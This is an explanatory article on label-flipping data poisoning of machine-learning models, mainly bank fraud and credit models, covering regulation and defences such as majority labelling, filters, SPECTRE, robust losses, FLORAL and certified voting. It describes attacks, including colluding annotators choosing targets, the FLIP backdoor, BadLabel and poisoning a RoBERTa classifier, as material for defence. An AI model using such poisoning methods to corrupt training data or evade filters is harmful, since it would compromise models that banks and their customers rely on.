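Regulators are mostly concerned about dependence on suppliers in general, and label poisoning is one of the risks it can create. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they already used AI, and third parties supplied about a third of the applications. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions, and the top three data suppliers accounted for 33%. The survey did not measure how often anyone corrupts a supplier's labels. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage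 in monitoring such risks.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 10 covers how developers collect and label that data. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would cover many credit models but not a typical card-fraud model. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

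The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to protect the integrity of their data, keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and assess whether they depend too heavily on any one supplier. European supervisors can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks in 2011 guidance on model risk to assess the quality of the data behind their models and to validate the models they buy as well as those they build.

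A bank can meet many of these requirements and still know little about who labelled a vendor's training data. Under DORA, contracts for services that support critical functions must give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank could use these rights to ask where the labels came from, who can change them and whether other customers' models depend on the same records.

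## Finding wrong labels, tolerating them, and proving limits on the damage

A bank can know who labelled its training set and still not know which labels are wrong. It can try to keep false labels out, find the ones that get in, train a model that tolerates the rest, or prove that a given number of them could not have changed a prediction. Most defences handle scattered errors well but do much worse when an attacker gives similar examples the same wrong label. Some also mistake correctly labelled examples of a rare class for errors.

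### Collecting labels

Recording each label's source, or provenance, lets a bank that catches a dishonest investigator withdraw every label that person entered. The records can also reveal odd patterns, such as a contractor who finds far less gift card fraud than colleagues with similar cases, but they can't prevent someone from flipping a label.

To stop one person from deciding a label, a developer can have three annotators label each item and keep the majority answer. If 10% of annotators are hostile and always answer wrongly, the others never make mistakes, and the platform assigns annotators at random, a false majority is as rare as with three people who each make honest mistakes 10% of the time:

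3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

With five annotators per item, the figure drops to 0.9%, at five times the labour.

This calculation doesn't hold if workers collude. Suppose 100 workers, ten of them hostile, each give 300 answers, so 10,000 items get three answers each. Random assignment puts two or more hostile workers on about 280 items. If workers can choose their own items, the ten can work in pairs and use their 3,000 answers to falsify 1,500 items. That is more than the 1,000 they could have falsified with one annotator per item, because each worker would then have given only 100 answers.

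Colluders can also exploit random assignment. By comparing notes, they can find the 280 items where they hold a majority, lie only on those, and answer honestly on the rest. A platform that scores workers by how often they agree with the majority will then penalise the honest worker they outvoted. Collusion helps even more when there are many classes. With ten classes, two hostile workers who each pick a wrong answer at random will match only one time in nine, while colluders can agree on the same wrong answer in advance.

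Jha and colleagues argue that crowd labels are so noisy that a colluding group can easily go unnoticed. But assigning images to workers at random would make it hard for the group to choose its targets. FLIP, their attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, requires changing the labels of 1,500 specific images out of 50,000. Colluders who made up 10% of the workers would control the labels of about 1,400 images, but only about 42 of the 1,500 they wanted. They could recompute the attack for the images they controlled, but it would probably be much weaker.

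Developers often mix test items with known answers into the labelling work. These catch careless workers but can miss someone who deliberately mislabels only gift card purchases, unless the test items include some. Repeated labelling also requires more than one person who can judge the item. Two investigators can review the same suspicious payment, but only the cardholder knows whether a disputed purchase was genuine.

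### Filtering out suspicious labels

After collecting data, a developer can look for labels that don't fit their inputs. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a method that compares each training example with the k examples most similar to it. If the fraction of these neighbours that share the most common label is at least a threshold η, the method gives the example that label too. With k = 10 and η = 0.7, a payment labelled "legitimate" is relabelled "fraud" if eight of its neighbours are labelled "fraud", but keeps its label if only six are.

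The paper tested relabelling on linear classifiers for tumours, spam and handwritten digits, each trained on only 100 examples. The attacker chose which labels to flip one at a time, retraining the classifier for every candidate and keeping the most harmful flip. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 6. With relabelling, the error rate was about the same as without an attack for tumours and spam, and slightly higher for digits. The defender needed a small set of trusted labels to choose k.

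Relabelling slightly raised the error rate when there was no attack, probably because it changed some correct labels. According to the paper, such mistakes should be mostly harmless because they should affect both classes about equally. An equal effect is unlikely in fraud detection, where one class is rare. Suppose a new type of fraud resembles some legitimate purchases, so that each fraud has four fraudulent neighbours and six legitimate ones. With η = 0.6, the filter would relabel all of these frauds as legitimate, which is the change an attacker would want to make.

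When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, relabelling can be worse than no defence. Bal and colleagues flipped the labels of the most influential film reviews in a training set and compared support vector machines (SVMs) trained with and without the relabelling filter. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 70.6% with the filter and 85.8% without it. The filter did not help at any lower level of poisoning. The flipped labels may have formed local majorities, which the filter copied onto correctly labelled neighbours.

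Confident learning uses a model's predictions instead of neighbours. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no prediction comes from a model that has memorised the label. The developer then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the models give that class across the examples labelled with it. If the threshold for fraud is 0.7, a payment labelled "legitimate" but given a 0.9 probability of fraud is a suspected error. The developer counts these suspected errors to estimate how often one class is mislabelled as another, and removes or rechecks the most suspicious examples. The estimate assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the class, which is rarely true of a targeted attack.

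Loss-based filters are simpler. The developer trains a network briefly, stopping before it memorises many wrong labels, and then removes the examples with the highest loss or gives them less weight.

Both methods can fail when most labels in a group are wrong. Suppose an attacker flips the labels on 8,000 of 10,000 fraudulent gift card purchases, and the network follows the local majority, giving every purchase in the group a fraud probability of 0.2. Confident learning flags none of the flips, because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.7. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on a false label and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on a correct one, so a loss-based filter would remove the 2,000 correct labels first. The BadLabel attack exploits a similar weakness in DivideMix, which separates examples by their loss.

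A correctly labelled example of a new fraud can also have a high loss, because the network has seen few others like it. A bank can keep such examples by sending suspicious ones to an investigator instead of deleting them. If a filter flags 1% of a million labels and each check takes five minutes, the review will take about 830 hours.

### Backdoor filters

Filters designed for backdoors search a network's internal representations of the training examples. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, removes examples whose representations look out of place in their labelled class, and trains again. One filter splits a class into groups with k-means clustering and looks for a suspicious one. Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which a class varies most, and removes the examples farthest along it. SPECTRE estimates how ordinary examples vary, using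 statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, then looks for examples that don't fit the estimate.

Jha and colleagues tested all three against FLIP on CIFAR-10. The table shows the trigger success rate with 1,000 flipped labels.

| Trigger | No filter | k-means | PCA | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 99.4% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Small patch in each corner | 99.5% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 0.7% |
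| Three altered pixels | 21.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

SPECTRE was still effective with 1,500 flipped labels, when the trigger success rate was 1.7% for stripes and 3.4% for patches. It also restored most of the accuracy lost on ordinary images. With stripes and 1,000 flips, that accuracy was 92.1% with SPECTRE and 90.7% with no filter. The k-means filter was less consistent, as the three-pixel trigger's success rate was 1.5% with 1,000 flips but 30.4% with 1,500.

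According to Jha and colleagues, SPECTRE also stops stronger attacks that alter the images. But they did not design FLIP to evade SPECTRE. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for flips that leave less trace in the representations, which they suggest as a direction for future work.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

As BadLabel showed, early stopping protects mainly against random flips. Another approach is to change the loss function so that a surprising label has less influence. Under cross-entropy, the loss grows without limit as a network becomes more certain that a label is wrong. A more robust alternative, the mean absolute error, sets the loss at 1 − p for the label "fraud" and at p for "legitimate", where p is the predicted probability of fraud. Since p changes with the network's score at the rate p(1 − p), both labels pull on the score with the strength

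p(1 − p).

When the model assigns a fraud case a probability of p = 0.99 of being fraud, a correct label and a flipped one pull in opposite directions with equal strength, 0.0099. Under cross-entropy, the flipped label would pull 99 times as hard as the correct one. If a share q of the labels on identical frauds is wrong, the net pull towards the right answer is (1 − 2q) × p(1 − p). As long as q is below 50%, p keeps rising towards 1, whereas under cross-entropy it would settle at 1 − q.

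The drawback of mean absolute error is that the network learns rare cases slowly. If it initially gives a new type of fraud p = 0.01, a correct label pulls with a strength of 0.0099, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. The model's probabilities also become less informative. Suppose random flips leave only 40% of a group of frauds correctly labelled. With cross-entropy, the bank can still catch them by lowering its threshold. Mean absolute error pushes p towards 0, so lowering the threshold no longer helps. Some losses are a compromise between the two.

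Adversarial training simulates attacks while the model learns. Bal and colleagues' FLORAL applies it to an SVM. In every round, FLORAL runs their attack on support vectors, which flips the labels of k examples chosen at random from the B examples with the largest SVM weights (B was twice k in the experiments). Using the altered labels, it then takes one gradient step on the weights and moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the SVM's constraints.

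Some of the examples FLORAL picks already have false labels, and flipping a false label restores the true one when there are only two classes. Bal and colleagues report that the method corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels. To use FLORAL with a deep network, a developer trains the SVM on the representations from the network's last layer. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled film reviews after an attacker flipped the most influential training labels. The last column gives the results for RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning.

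| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 83.6% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

With 40% of labels poisoned, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by more than nine points, but the ordinary SVM got nearly all of this gain without adversarial training. At 10%, already a large budget for most attackers, the poisoning did almost no damage for a defense to prevent.

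FLORAL improved accuracy more on an artificial dataset of two-dimensional points. With 25% of labels flipped, it reached 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM and 64.7% for an ordinary neural network. A network adversarially trained to resist altered inputs reached 65.5%, so that training barely helped against false labels. Bal and colleagues also got good results when they tested FLORAL against three attacks from earlier research, but they caution that its effectiveness may vary with the attack.

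### Certificates from random relabelling

All the defences described so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that a stated number of label flips, however the attacker chooses them, cannot change a given prediction. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for at least r flips.

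*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* obtains certificates by adding noise to the labels. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier on the result and recording its prediction, then repeating this for every possible pattern of flips. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer is most likely over all these patterns. Let p be the probability of that answer. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly alters the mix of noisy datasets, because noise already flips many labels. With two classes, the answer therefore can't change as long as the number of flips r satisfies

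r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln(q / (1 − q))).

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the formula certifies four flips. Certifying 18 flips requires p = 0.999999. With more noise, the formula certifies more flips for the same p, but the classifiers disagree more, which lowers p. The paper also derives a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer to compute.

Training a deep network on every noisy dataset would be impossible, so the method uses a linear classifier on fixed features. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the method can bound p without retraining. The features must come from another task or a method that uses no labels, because poisoned labels could otherwise corrupt them.

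On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, a simple attack could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels per prediction. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips. The noise also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On handwritten ones and sevens, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

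### Certificates from voting

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi describe a method that works with deep networks. A fixed rule, based only on the inputs, divides the training examples into k groups. The developer trains one model per group, and the models vote on each prediction. Each model can train on all the inputs, because a label-flipping attacker leaves them unchanged, but only on the labels from its own group.

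A flipped label therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose 101 models vote 62 to 39 that a payment is fraudulent. Each vote that switches sides narrows the margin of 23 by two. After 11 label flips, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the answer is still "fraud", but a twelfth could reverse it. In general, the certified number of label flips is half the margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

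The rule for dividing the examples must ignore their labels. Otherwise, flipping a label could move an example to another group and change two votes. Relabelling examples by their nearest neighbours before dividing the data also invalidates the certificate, because one flip may then alter labels in several groups. Doing this filtering within each group instead keeps the certificate valid.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 600 label flips, or 1% of the training labels, with a clean accuracy above 93%. Half of the images in a traffic sign dataset with 43 classes were certified against 176 flips. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups was 50% at 392 flips.

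A bank can use this certificate even if its labels are already poisoned. If its models vote 62 to 39 and the attacker has flipped no more than 11 labels, the correct labels would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the flips would not be the cause. The protection also extends to backdoors, but only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data (Wang and Feizi, 2023, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*).

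### The price of more votes

More groups allow larger certificates, because the certificate for k models can never exceed k/2 flips. But each model then learns from fewer labels. If a bank divides a million payments with 2,000 frauds into 1,000 groups, each model will train on about two frauds.

Gosch and colleagues found this problem in graph data, where a model classifies each item partly by its links to others. On a graph of research papers in seven classes, an ordinary model was right about 79% of the time. When they divided the labels among 80 models, accuracy fell to about 40%. With 281 models, each would have only four labels on average, fewer than the seven classes.

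Their remedy is self-training within each group. A model's few labels spread along the links to neighbouring items. The model then trains on these labels and adds its own most confident predictions as further labels. No labels pass between groups, so a flipped label still affects only one vote. This raised accuracy back to about 80%. However, the method assumes that linked items usually belong to the same class, which may not hold for fraud if criminals mostly deal with honest customers.

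Wang and Feizi measured computing time on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs. Because a network's computation grows roughly with the square of its layer width, they divided the width by the square root of the number of models. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Classifying 50,000 images took the 16 networks 119 seconds, compared with 15 for the single network, or 78 compared with 14 when using larger batches. But with 16 votes, the method can certify a prediction against at most eight flipped labels, about 0.0006% of the total.

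*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate roughly N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the voting models learn from as few examples as possible. For a bank with 2,000 frauds whose models each need 50 to learn from, N/n is 40, and 40 models could certify at most 20 flips.

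Grouping labels by their source could make voting more useful. If a developer puts all of an annotator's labels in the same group, that annotator can change only one vote, no matter how many labels they falsify. A vote of 62 to 39 would then be safe against 11 dishonest annotators, not just 11 flipped labels. A fraud-detection consortium could similarly train one model per member bank, although banks with few fraud cases would contribute poor models. Wang and Feizi describe a related method that groups data by when it was collected, which protects against attacks that began recently or lasted only a short time.

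### Exact certificates

Voting certificates can understate how many flipped labels a prediction withstands, because they assume that a single flip always changes a model's vote. An exact certificate gives the true limit. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) derived the first one for neural networks. The method relies on a known result that an infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as an SVM with a particular measure of similarity between examples. A set of equations and inequalities fully describes the trained SVM. Adding these to the attacker's problem as constraints lets a standard solver search over the flips and the resulting model together. The solver either finds an allowed set of flips that changes the prediction or proves that none exists.

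The search can take exponentially long, and Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 training labels. Many of the experiments used 20, so a 5% budget allowed one flip. On one two-class graph, the most robust network had a certified accuracy of 79.1% against a single flip, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the links.

Those figures are for an attacker who can choose different flips for each test item. In practice, an attacker who wants to do general damage has to pick one set of flips for the whole test set, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated certificates for this case. On the same graph, the share of one common network's predictions that no attacker could change was 86.4% with one flip, 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three. For several networks, this share then hardly fell until the attacker could flip 30% of the labels, and the researchers could not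 fully explain why.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* makes exact certificates practical for larger datasets by training the SVM so that each label has a fixed effect on the score. It also combines these certificates with voting. In the example of 62 votes to 39, an attacker must change 12 votes. If each of the 12 easiest models to change needs at least five flips, the attacker needs at least 60 flips, so the certificate rises from 11 flips to 59.

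With this extra information, using fewer models can give larger certificates. For one type of model on CIFAR-10, the median certificate among correctly classified images was 219 flips with 10 groups and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it was 356 with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the data sometimes had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type. On CIFAR-10, some predictions had certificates for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

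These results should be read cautiously. The median of 219 is well below the 392 flips that Gosch and colleagues cite for ordinary voting with other models. The CIFAR-10 networks also had no nonlinear layers and took fixed features as input, so they were equivalent to linear classifiers. For a real network whose narrowest layer has width w, the guarantee is only approximate, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to ln w / √w as w grows.

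### The defences compared

| Defence | What it assumes | Cost | Attacker's aims it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators per item | Hostile annotators are few and can't choose items together | Three or more times the labour | All three, until colluders gain a majority |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Most similar examples have correct labels | A small loss of clean accuracy, a trusted validation set and some rare cases | General damage |
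| Confident learning | Errors depend on the class, not the example | Several training runs and time to check suspicious labels | General damage |
| Loss-based filters | The network learns correct labels first | Some honest rare cases | General damage from scattered flips |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned examples have unusual representations | An extra training run, with no loss of clean accuracy in the FLIP tests | Backdoors |
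| Early stopping | The network learns correct labels first | Patterns that the network would have learned late | General damage from scattered flips |
| Mean absolute error | Most labels on similar examples are correct | Slow learning of rare cases and less informative probabilities | General damage |
| FLORAL | Attackers target the most influential examples | Repeated simulated attacks, with no loss of clean accuracy on film reviews | General damage |
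| Randomised smoothing | Fixed features untouched by poisoned labels | 4.6 points of clean accuracy on ones and sevens | All three, up to the certified number of flips |
| Partitioned voting | Trustworthy inputs and enough labels in every group | Slower predictions and lower accuracy when labels are scarce | All three, up to the certified number of flips |
| Exact certificates | Very wide networks | Long computation, or restrictions on the model | Chosen errors and general damage, up to the certified number of flips |
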